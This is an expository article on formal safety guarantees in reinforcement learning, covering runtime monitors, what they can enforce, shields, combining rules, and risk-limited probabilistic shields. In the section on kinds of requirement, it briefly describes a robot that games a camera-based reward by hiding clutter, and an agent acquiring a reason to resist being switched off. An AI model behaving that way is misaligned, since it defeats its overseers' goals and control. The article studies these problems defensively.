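# Formal guarantees for several safety properties during reinforcement learning

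## What it means to guarantee safety while an agent is still learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use it to train robots and game-playing programs, and as one step in making large language models. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also meet some requirement, such as never hitting a person. A small part of that work includes a mathematical proof that the agent will meet the requirement while it is still learning.

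Each such proof covers one requirement, but people usually want an agent to meet several at once. So it matters whether a proof for one requirement helps to prove the others.

### Why a safe result does not make the learning safe

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a household robot, the state might include its position, its battery charge, what it is holding and where the people are.

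A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action based on what it has observed. A run is one complete sequence of states and actions. The usual aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The agent normally does not know $P$, so it has to explore by taking actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. Some of these actions can be unsafe even if the final policy is safe. For example, a robot can drop four hundred plates during training before it learns a policy that never drops one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem with a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly.

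Most popular algorithms do not guarantee safety during training. They typically assign a cost to bad events, cap the expected total cost, and add a penalty whose weight rises when the policy exceeds the cap. The policy therefore has to exceed the cap before the weight rises. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that such methods often violate the constraint heavily during training, with the policy moving in and out of the permitted region.

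*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) tabulates the guarantees of different algorithms. Among those that cap expected total cost and learn by acting in the environment, it lists only DOPE as guaranteeing safety during training. Five others guarantee safety only after convergence, and the rest have no guarantee.

### Four kinds of requirement

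In computer science, a property is a set of allowed runs. An agent has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. Checking whether a run belongs requires looking only at that run.

"The robot never carries a hot pan while a child is in the kitchen" is a never-property. Any violation shows at some finite moment, and nothing the robot does afterwards repairs it. Formally, if a run $\sigma$ is outside the set $P$ of allowed runs, then some finite beginning of $\sigma$ has no continuation inside $P$:

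$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P.$$

"The robot eventually returns to its charger" is an eventually-property. However long the robot has wandered, it may still go back, so every finite beginning has an allowed continuation and no finite observation can show a violation. Adding a deadline, as in "the robot returns to its charger within two hours", makes the requirement a never-property, because any violation can be observed once the two hours are up. Many requirements mix both kinds, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every property is the combination of one never-property and one eventually-property.

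Some requirements are hyperproperties rather than properties, meaning that they apply to a set of runs taken together. Suppose a courier at the front door should not be able to tell whether the owner is home. A run in which the robot takes forty seconds to open the door is harmless in itself, but the robot leaks this information if it takes forty seconds when she is in and ten when she is out. Detecting the leak requires comparing runs.

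Removing some of an agent's possible runs can break a hyperproperty such as secrecy, although it can never break a property that only requires something never to happen. For example, a robot whose delays vary at random reveals nothing about whether its owner is home. If some of those delays become impossible on days when the owner is away, a courier who notices the delays can start to guess when the owner is out.

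The fourth kind concerns what the agent learns to pursue. Suppose the robot receives reward whenever a ceiling camera shows a tidy room. It may learn to tidy, or it may learn to move clutter out of the camera's view. If the only hidden spot in the training flat is the cupboard where everything belongs, both goals produce the same behavior during training. In a house with a large sofa, a robot that learned to hide clutter starts pushing laundry behind the sofa.

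Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and Goodall and colleagues list it separately from safe exploration among the problems that safety work has to solve. Nobody could tell the two robots apart from records of their training runs, so the requirement has to apply to the policy's behaviour in situations that have not yet come up, or to whatever inside the agent produces that behaviour. "Does not learn to resist being switched off" is at least partly a requirement of this kind. A never-property can forbid the event of blocking the switch, but not the agent's acquiring a reason to block it.

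### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

The simplest way to impose a requirement on an agent that nobody fully understands is to add a monitor, a finite-state machine that reads the run step by step and reports any violation. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out what such a monitor can achieve if it can also stop the run just before the violating step. The paper is about computer security, but its argument doesn't depend on anything specific to that field.

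The monitor reads only one run, so it cannot enforce hyperproperties, which depend on comparing runs. It also cannot see the future. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor must reject it, even if some continuation would have made it acceptable, because the run might end there. Any rejection must come after finitely many steps. Together, these conditions define a never-property.

Schneider's example forbids sending a message after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The second state has no transition for a send, so an attempted send ends the run. No monitor of this kind can enforce "eventually returns to the charger", because there is no point at which stopping the robot would be justified, and stopping it would guarantee that it never returns.

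The result runs in one direction. A stopping monitor enforces only never-properties, but some never-properties escape it too. Schneider already noted the case of a real-time deadline: halting a program does not halt the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this into an exact condition by separating events that the monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe. They compare two rules:

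- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this, since it watches the failure and the clock and blocks the login.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. A monitor cannot enforce this. After a request and three clock ticks nothing has gone wrong yet, and the fourth tick, which is the violation, is beyond its control.

Both are never-properties, but they differ in whether the monitor can veto the final step that violates them. For physical agents, this seems to me the more important limit, because momentum, like the clock, continues regardless of what the monitor vetoes. If the monitor cuts power to a robot halfway down the stairs with a full tray, the tray keeps moving.

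A monitor can enforce more properties if it can suppress a program's actions and insert its own, as Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program runs as if they had taken effect, then release them all once the series becomes acceptable, much as a database commits a transaction. It can enforce every reasonable property that allows an infinite run exactly when it allows infinitely many of the run's beginnings. This class includes the never-properties and some eventually-properties, such as the requirement that a program that does anything at all must eventually perform an audit.

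However, a monitor can pretend that an action has happened only if it doesn't need the action's real result in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot hold back an e-mail, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Most robot actions have the same limitation, so shields, which replace a forbidden action instead of ending the run, gain less from the ability to pretend than software monitors do.

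### How strong a guarantee is

Two methods can both "guarantee" the same property and mean very different things by it.

The strongest guarantee covers every run the environment can produce. A slightly weaker one allows exceptions with total probability zero. For never-properties in an MDP with finitely many states, the two are equivalent, because a violation happens within finitely many steps and any finite sequence that can occur has positive probability. They can differ for eventually-properties. For example, a robot that flips a coin repeatedly and leaves the house when it lands heads will leave with probability one, but it could also flip tails forever and never leave.

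Another kind of guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for some small $\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives one in which the probability covers the whole of training. If training starts from a safe policy, then with probability at least $1-K\bar\delta$, all of the first $K$ policy updates keep the constraint violation below a margin. The margin is the bias in the algorithm's estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks as the algorithm collects more trial episodes per update.

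The constraint can be a probability, such as "at most a 1% chance of collision per episode". The theorem then gives high confidence that every policy used in training has a low collision rate, but collisions can still happen. With a thousand updates, a hundred episodes per update and a 1% collision rate, about a thousand collisions would be consistent with the guarantee. Mestres and colleagues also say that their robot experiments do not meet all the theorem's assumptions.

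In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) use another method to guarantee safety with high probability throughout learning. Their agent samples a finite set of models of how the environment might work and picks behaviour that satisfies the constraints in all of them. The proof assumes regularity conditions on the environment.

A guarantee in expectation limits the average over runs but not what happens in any single run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example. In one state, going left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage and keeps the agent in that state, while going right ends the episode. Under a hard limit of 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always 5. Under a limit of 5 on *expected* damage, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time.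 The average damage is again 5, but one episode in six has no damage and about 13% have more than 10 units.

An expected-cost limit can still imply something about single runs if it is tight enough. Wachi and colleagues use the inequality

$$\Pr[\text{the run is ever unsafe}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}],$$

so capping the expected number of unsafe steps at 0.01 caps the chance of any violation at 1%. A cap of 5 yields nothing. Discounting weakens such limits further, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start.

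For safety during learning, the weakest guarantee is one that holds only in the limit, once learning has converged, because it allows any finite number of accidents before then.

### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

All of these guarantees rest on assumptions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

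In one possible world the first action is the good one, and in another the second is. The agent has the same information in both, so it picks the first action with the same probability $p$ in both. It lands in Hell with probability $1-p$ in one world and $p$ in the other, and at least one of these probabilities is a half or more. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, then in that world the agent loses on average at least $T/2$ over $T$ steps compared with an agent that knew the good action. This holds for any algorithm, and more experience does not help because the first action determines where the agent stays.

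A third, harmless action, such as standing still, would keep the agent out of Hell, but the agent would need outside knowledge that the action was harmless. By taking it, the agent would also miss Heaven.

Plaut and colleagues group the ways to address this problem into three. The first is to assume that every error is recoverable, for example because someone resets the agent periodically. Most of learning theory does this, but the assumption is unrealistic for errors like car crashes. A subtler version compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current state, so an agent stuck in a terrible state can still score well. The second is to give the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of catastrophic actions or a policy known to be safe. The third is to let the agent ask a mentor, a trusted human or policy that can take over a decision.

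When mistakes can be irreversible, every guarantee of safety during learning depends on something the agent did not learn for itself. For shields, Goodall and colleagues state that exact knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics can support a guarantee for every run, while a model learned from data supports at best a high-confidence guarantee.

### Three ways a guarantee might carry over

Suppose a method provably keeps a robot from carrying hot pans near children. Asking whether it also works for other properties means asking three questions, which can have different answers.

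Stopping monitors largely work for other properties of the same kind, since Schneider's construction accepts any never-property that a suitable machine can recognise, provided the monitor can block the offending step. The remaining work is to describe the new events. A rule against sending messages covers only the ways of sending one that have been listed, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside the system. For a household robot that must never reveal the door code, the list of ways to reveal it is long.

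By Schneider's theorem, a monitor cannot enforce properties other than never-properties, so the usual approach is to enforce a never-property in their place. For example, a monitor cannot enforce secrecy about whether the owner is home, but it can enforce "never open the door except exactly sixty seconds after the bell". This rule stops the timing of the door's opening from revealing whether the owner is home, but it makes every visitor wait a minute.

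Stopping monitors can enforce several properties at once if they run side by side and any one of them can end the run. This relies on stopping always being acceptable. A robot that must never leave a lit stove and never stay in the kitchen with a child can obey either rule alone, but it has no permitted move if a child walks in while it is cooking. Probabilistic guarantees also weaken when combined. If each of ten properties is guaranteed with probability 99%, the union bound guarantees all ten together with probability only 90%. Adding a second monitor can also break a hyperproperty that previously held. For example, if a new rule keeps the robot out of the hall while the baby sleeps, a courier at the door can now learn when the baby is asleep.

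## Shields that block actions leading to forbidden events

The robot at the lit stove had no permitted move left because its monitors acted only when the next step would break a rule. A shield acts earlier, blocking any action after which a violation might become unavoidable, however far off the violation is, and it always leaves at least one action available.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield for a reinforcement learner. One of its examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, and the agent must learn to run the tank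 using little energy.

The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. A monitor that checked only for overflow would not react until 100 litres, when the valve might have to stay open for two more seconds. The shield also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres. Both limits follow from the rules and the flow rates, so nobody has to work them out by hand.

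### From a rule to a monitor

The first step is to write the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL). A formula starts from simple statements such as "the valve is open" and combines them with "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. $\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every step, $\mathbf{X}\,p$ that it holds at the next step, and $\mathbf{F}\,p$ that it holds eventually. The rule for closing the valve is

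$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed})\big).$$

A shield of this kind needs a never-property. Goodall and colleagues give a simple grammar that produces only never-properties. It leaves out "eventually" and "until", and allows "not" only in front of simple statements. Without the restriction on "not", "eventually $p$" could be written as "not always not $p$". A program can turn any formula in this grammar into a monitor that reaches an error state exactly when no continuation of the run could satisfy the formula.

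Take the rule "whenever $a$ holds, $b$ must hold next", or $\mathbf{G}(a \rightarrow \mathbf{X}b)$. For a kitchen robot, $a$ could be "the robot is opening the oven" and $b$ "the warning light is on". The monitor needs three states:

| Monitor state | What it reads | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| $q_0$: nothing is due | no $a$ | $q_0$ |
| | $a$ | $q_1$ |
| $q_1$: $b$ is due now | $b$ without $a$ | $q_0$ |
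| | $b$ together with $a$ | $q_1$ |
| | no $b$ | $q_2$ |
| $q_2$: error | anything | $q_2$ |

### Combining the monitor with the environment

The second step is to run the monitor and the environment together. Each combined state is a pair $(s,q)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment and $q$ the state of the monitor. If $L(s')$ is the set of simple statements that hold in $s'$, and $\delta$ is the monitor's transition function, then

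$$P^{\otimes}\big((s',q') \mid (s,q), u\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,u) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $u$ is the agent's action. The environment moves with its usual probabilities, and the monitor reads the label of the state it moves to.

Goodall and colleagues work through a small example. Both $a$ and $b$ hold in the starting state $s_1$. An action there leads with probability 0.7 to $s_2$, where only $b$ holds, and with probability 0.3 to $s_3$, where only $a$ holds.

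- At the start, the monitor reads $a$ and $b$ and moves from $q_0$ to $q_1$. The combined run therefore starts in $(s_1,q_1)$, with $b$ due at the next step.
- If the environment moves to $s_2$, the monitor reads $b$ without $a$ and returns to $q_0$. The new combined state is $(s_2,q_0)$.
- If the environment moves to $s_3$, the monitor finds no $b$ and enters the error state. The new combined state is $(s_3,q_2)$.

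The rule about the order of events is now a rule never to enter a pair that contains $q_2$. The probability that a policy obeys the original rule is exactly one minus the probability that it ever enters such a pair. The monitor's state also records the history that the rule depends on. A kitchen can look the same whether or not a warning light is due, but these are different combined states, so the agent can act differently in them.

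### Finding the actions that keep safety possible

The third step is to find the states from which the agent can avoid errors forever. The algorithm removes every combined state that contains an error. It then removes every state in which all available actions might lead to a removed state, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. The remaining set $W$ is called the winning region. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in $W$:

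$$\text{allowed}(s,q) = \{\,u : \text{every } (s',q') \text{ with } P^{\otimes}((s',q') \mid (s,q),u) > 0 \text{ lies in } W\,\}.$$

In the example above, the action at $(s_1,q_1)$ has a 30% chance of leading to an error. If it is the only action there, the algorithm removes $(s_1,q_1)$ too, and no shield can protect a robot that starts there. If the robot could also take an action that always leads to $s_2$, and could stay safe from $(s_2,q_0)$ onwards, then $(s_1,q_1)$ would stay in $W$ and the shield would allow only that second action.

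The calculation depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are, so Alshiekh and colleagues can replace the full environment with a coarse model that lists what might happen after each action. They treat the problem as a game in which, at each turn, the environment picks any observation the model permits and then the agent picks an action. The agent wins if no error ever occurs. For the tank, the game has 602 states after they merge all errors into one state and all departures from the model into another.

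The resulting shield provably prevents the agent from ever breaking the rule, whatever the agent has learned, as long as the environment is consistent with the model. It also provably blocks no more actions than it must. For every blocked action, there is some environment consistent with the model in which taking the action creates a chance of violation that no later choice can remove.

The guarantee holds only if the model includes all real behaviour. The agent automatically wins the game if the environment does something the model excludes, so the shield does not guard against it. If the inlet pump could deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102, and the proof would not apply. The method also needs a finite number of states, so continuous quantities such as speed have to be rounded first.

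Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that shields also depend on perception. A shield can keep a vehicle out of states marked "collision", but it cannot make the vision system recognise a pedestrian.

### Before or after the learner

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. In the first case, it gives the learner a list of allowed actions at each step, which requires a learning algorithm that can choose from such a list. In the second, it checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. This works with almost any learning algorithm, and also with a policy that no longer learns.

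When a shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide how the learner should use the reward that follows. Suppose the agent chooses to open the valve at 95 litres, but the shield keeps it closed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The learner can record a penalty for the unsafe choice, which discourages it but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids it. Or it can credit the unsafe choice with the reward, which gives the learner no reason to stop making that choice. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training.

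The shield therefore guarantees only that the agent and shield together obey the rule. The policy alone may still choose to open the valve at 95 litres every time. The guarantee is similarly limited for a learner that picks from a list of allowed actions, which never tries the blocked ones and so learns nothing about them.

A shield does not stop a learner from converging if three conditions hold. The shield's restrictions must not change during training. The learner must see the shield's state as well as the environment's, because the shield may allow different actions at the same water level depending on when the valve last moved. And when a shield placed after the learner has to choose a replacement action, it must do so by a fixed rule or with fixed probabilities. The shield and the environment then form an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs converges on this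 one, to the best policy the shield allows. This argument relies on the algorithm's existing convergence proof, so it provides no guarantee for a deep neural network without one.

The second condition is unnecessary for the simplest rules. If a rule only forbids certain states, its monitor needs no memory. If the coarse model's state can also be determined from the current observation, the learner does not need to observe the shield's state.

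### What the experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and the water tank.

| Setting | Rules | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with four bombs | Never crash; never stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds | The shielded agent reached the top score. An unshielded agent with large penalties did not. |
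| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Never crash | 0.6 seconds | Only one shielded version found the best route. |
| Car driving around a block | Never hit a wall | 2 seconds | The shielded car never crashed and learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end. |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; do not surface with enough oxygen and no rescued divers | Not reported | The shielded agent scored about the same and broke neither rule. |
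| Water tank | Both tank rules | Under 1 second | Both agents found the best policy, the shielded one much sooner. |

In the 15×9 grid, the successful agent submitted a ranked list of three actions at each step, and the shield used the first safe one. The agent received no penalty when the shield overrode it. Agents that submitted only one action, or that received penalties, learned worse routes. So how corrections are made can affect the final policy even when the shield enforces the same rule.

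The absence of violations follows from the proof, so it mostly confirms that the software worked. The effect on learning is more informative, and the shielded agents did at least as well as the others in these tests. But good models made the tests easier. The grid models were exact, and in *Seaquest* the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the learner saw only the screen.

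*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduces a software library for computing shields and a set of grid worlds called MiniGridSafe. The shields can allow a risky action if its risk is at most a chosen threshold. An action's risk is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible.

In Pranger and Könighofer's first experiment, an agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava. It slips north or south with probability 0.1, depending on the tilt of the tile. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. They compared shielded training at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 with unshielded training, averaging five runs of each. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal reasonably well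 but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

In the second experiment, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent, with the same rewards for success and failure as before and a penalty of 0.01 per step. The shield had a threshold of zero and was designed for an opponent that might do anything, although the opponent in the experiment followed a fixed route. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the opponent caught it more and more often.

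MiniGridSafe generates the shield's model directly from the environment, so these experiments do not test what happens when the model is wrong. The software must also list every state, which limits it to small environments.

A threshold above zero also does not guarantee that the total risk stays below that threshold. The risk calculation assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the current action, but the shield does not make it do so. At the next step, the agent can take another risk just below the threshold. An agent that takes a 1% risk at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one accident. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a policy meets its limit only if it takes a risky action at most once, but the shield allows that action every time. This problem does not occur at a threshold of zero, because there is no risk to accumulate.

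A shield that allows no risk can slow learning and reduce reward. In a demonstration in the same article, a drone had to deliver a package in wind that pushed it off course with probability 0.05. With a risk threshold of zero, the drone flew a long way around a building. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings, learned faster and collected more reward than either the zero-risk drone or the unshielded one.

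### Adding a second rule

Several never-properties taken together form another never-property, because a run that breaks the combination breaks at least one of the rules within a finite number of steps. The designer can therefore join the rules with "and" and compute a single shield in the same way. Alshiekh and colleagues did this for the 9×9 grid, *Seaquest* and the water tank, each of which had two rules.

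With a threshold of zero, adding rules does not weaken the guarantee, unlike probabilistic guarantees combined with a union bound. However, the rules must be compatible. If the starting state is outside their joint winning region, no shield can enforce them all, and the designer has to relax a rule or change the environment.

Computing a separate shield for each rule, then allowing only the actions that every shield allows, can fail. Suppose a delivery cart is moving along a corridor towards a junction. It can turn back in the corridor, but once in the junction it has to go left or right. Going left takes it over a wet floor, which breaks rule A, and going right takes it into a room with a sleeping baby, which breaks rule B.

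| Place and action | Shield for A | Shield for B | Both shields stacked | One joint shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: turn back | allows | allows | allow | allows |
| Corridor: enter the junction | allows | allows | allow | blocks |
| Junction: left | blocks | allows | block | cart never gets here |
| Junction: right | allows | blocks | block | cart never gets here |

Each shield is correct for its own rule. The shield for A lets the cart enter the junction because the cart can still go right, and the shield for B lets the cart enter because it can still go left. At the junction, the shield for A allows only right and the shield for B allows only left, so no action is allowed by both.

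The joint calculation first removes the wet floor and the baby's room. Both actions at the junction now lead to removed states, so the calculation removes the junction too. The corridor remains because the cart can still turn back there, and the joint shield blocks the step into the junction. If the cart could not turn back, the calculation would also remove the corridor, and the shield would have to intervene earlier.

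Stacked shields can also hide the conflict. Suppose both shields are placed after the learner, one behind the other, and the cart chooses left. The shield for A changes this to right, and then the shield for B changes it back to left. The cart drives over the wet floor, so the order of the shields determines which rule it breaks.

In general, the joint winning region lies inside the overlap of the separate winning regions and can be smaller:

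$$W_{A \wedge B} \subseteq W_A \cap W_B.$$

Work on games contains the same warning. *Stability in Graphs and Games* (2016) combines strategies that each permit many moves, and notes that intersecting their permitted moves is not enough. The correct method starts with the shared moves and keeps removing states from which the agent could get stuck. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) gives a related test for a single monitor, which passes if every non-violating state has at least one non-violating next step. If the monitors also encode the layout of the junction, each rule passes this test on its own, but the two together fail it.

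### How the number of states grows

A joint shield has to keep track of every monitor at once, so the numbers of states multiply. An environment with 1,000 states and ten monitors with three states each gives up to

$$1{,}000 \times 3^{10} = 59{,}049{,}000$$

combined states. The time needed to solve the game grows in proportion to the size of the graph, so the tenth rule can triple the work.

The total is often smaller. If one of the three states in each monitor is an error state, as in the oven rule, the designer can merge every combination that contains an error into one error state. That leaves at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{10}$ (about a million) other states. Some combinations may also never occur, for instance when two monitors respond to the same event and always change together.

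How much a rule increases the number of combined states depends on how much its monitor has to remember. The monitor for a rule that only forbids certain places, such as "never enter the nursery", needs one working state and an error state, so even a hundred such rules leave the total almost unchanged. A monitor that has to remember one yes-or-no fact can double the total. Twenty such doublings would turn 1,000 states into about a billion, and thirty into about a trillion. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

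Adding rules also increases what the learner must handle, because the convergence argument requires it to observe the shield's state. Ten more rules might add only ten inputs to a neural network, but a learner that stores a separate value for each state and action would need a table about a thousand times larger.

### Building a joint shield from smaller parts

Several methods reduce this computation by solving smaller problems first. *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games* (2016) splits the possible errors into groups and solves a small game for each, using only the variables relevant to that group. If the agent cannot win one of the small games, it cannot win the whole game, and the program stops. Otherwise, the program combines the results, removes the choices they ruled out, and solves the full game, which would catch the junction case.

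The last step is sometimes unnecessary. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) proves that if two separately computed sets of restrictions do not conflict, their combination works from every state where both work separately. This guarantee depends on checking for conflicts. Two rules about different parts of a house may pass the check, but the rules at the junction would fail it.

Another approach divides the problem by agent. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, study a line of cars in which each car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the one in front. Every car except the leader has its own shield, which uses only the speeds of that car and the one in front, and the gap between them.

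Without further assumptions, this fails for every shielded car except the last one in the line. A car cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it, and after such a crash it stands still and can no longer control its distance to the car in front. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each car's shield assume that the car behind will not crash into that car, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The last car has no car behind it and needs no assumption, so the guarantees can be established from the last car forward without circular reasoning.

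Computing separate shields took far less time than computing a joint one. For three cars, the researchers stopped computing the joint shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they cut the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, computing one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for every shielded car in a line of ten.

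Separate shields avoid the junction's deadlock in this case because each one restricts a different car. If every shield leaves its car at least one action, the cars always have a joint action available. At the junction, however, both rules restrict the same steering decision. Separate shields therefore suit rules about different agents, or perhaps about a robot's wheels and its arm, better than competing rules about one choice. They also need suitable guarantees for each part, and Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art".

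Separate shields can also block too much. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. The agents could be two robots at a doorway too narrow for both, where 0 means wait and 1 means go. A shield that has to guarantee safety whatever the other robot does can never allow its own robot to go. Both robots therefore wait forever, which violates no never-property but prevents them from delivering anything.

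Their solution is a contract containing one promise for each agent. If the second robot promises always to wait, the first can go. The algorithm turns each promise into a monitor and combines the monitors with the environment. It accepts the contract only if the promises together imply the overall rule and the agents can keep them all at once by following separate lists of allowed actions. Because the algorithm checks all the promises together, they may depend on one another in a circle, which Brorholt and colleagues' method does not permit.

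The agents then learn under different accepted contracts and gradually favour the ones that earn more. They remain safe throughout as long as they switch contracts only between episodes. In three of the six test environments, the chosen rules allowed no safe division into separate shields without promises. Where such a division was possible, contracts earned more reward. However, the contract calculation again needs one monitor per promise, so the number of states grows again. The agents can also miss the best safe behaviour if no contract on the list allows it. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) applies a similar division to agents that see only part of their environment, solving linked submodels in parallel.

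Shields that allow some risk are harder to combine than shields with absolute guarantees, even when they enforce the same rule. If two correct shields give absolute guarantees for the same rule, a designer can allow every action that either shield allows, and the result is still safe. If the shields instead limit total risk, each might use the whole limit on a different action, so allowing both actions could exceed it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) therefore adds permitted choices one at a time and keeps each only if the enlarged shield still passes a safety check. The result depends on the order, because accepting a risky choice early can rule out others later.

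## Shields built from incomplete knowledge of the environment

To build a shield that allows no risk, a designer needs only a list of what might happen after each action. A shield that allows a 1% chance of an accident also requires the probability of each outcome, which designers rarely know exactly. Researchers have built shields using exact probabilities, ranges of probabilities, estimates made during training, or no model, and the guarantees generally weaken as less is known.

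### Limiting the risk of a whole run

Small risks add up over a run, so a shield that limits the total risk must track the risks the agent has already taken. Even a complete record is not enough, because the total also depends on what the agent would have done in situations that did not arise. Suppose a robot may have at most a 50% chance of breaking a plate. It starts in the kitchen or the hall with equal probability, and in either room it can work slowly, which is safe, or rush, which always breaks a plate. The robot meets the limit if it rushes only in the kitchen or only in the hall, but if it rushes in whichever room it starts in, it breaks a plate every time.

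When the robot rushes in the kitchen, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the hall. Blocking the robot interferes with a policy that may meet the limit, but allowing it to rush in both rooms exceeds the limit. Zero-risk shields can both enforce their limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* uses an example with this structure to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can do both.

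A shield can enforce the risk limit even if it blocks some acceptable policies. In one test, an unshielded agent managing a device's battery reached the forbidden state with probability 47.9%. A shield that capped the risk added at each step allowed every action, so the probability stayed at 47.9%. A shield designed to limit risk over the whole run to 5% kept the probability at 5.0% and allowed 85% of the agent's actions, compared with 77% for a zero-risk shield.

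Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take another approach, in which the agent has to declare how it will divide its risk. Each state carries an allowance $q$, which starts at the limit $p$ for the whole run. When the agent chooses an action $a$ in state $s$, it also chooses an allowance $q(s')$ for every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

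$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,q(s') \le q(s), \qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s'),$$

where $\beta(s')$ is the lowest probability of an eventual violation that any policy can achieve from $s'$. If the agent picks its action at random, the first condition applies to the average over actions.

In the plate example, the robot starts with an allowance of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the kitchen and 0 to the hall, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each, which lets it rush half the time in either room. It has to choose before it knows which room it will be in, and this choice gives the shield the missing information.

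The guarantee follows from the two conditions. The average allowance starts at $p$ and never rises, and an unsafe state requires an allowance of 1 because $\beta$ is 1 there. The probability of reaching an unsafe state therefore cannot exceed $p$, whatever the agent has learned. If $\beta$ is exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit.

The method requires the probabilities of all safety-relevant events, but not the rewards. For example, the shield's model for a Pacman game with a 1% limit left out the coins and still had more than 100,000 states. In all the test environments, the shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, especially when safety required a detour around lava. Two standard methods that cap expected cost learned the constraint but did not reach a good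 reward in every environment.

### When only ranges of probabilities are available

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each exact probability with a range. They treat the problem as a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary then picks probabilities within the ranges. The allowance rule stays the same, except that the average next allowance must not exceed the current one even under the adversary's worst choice.

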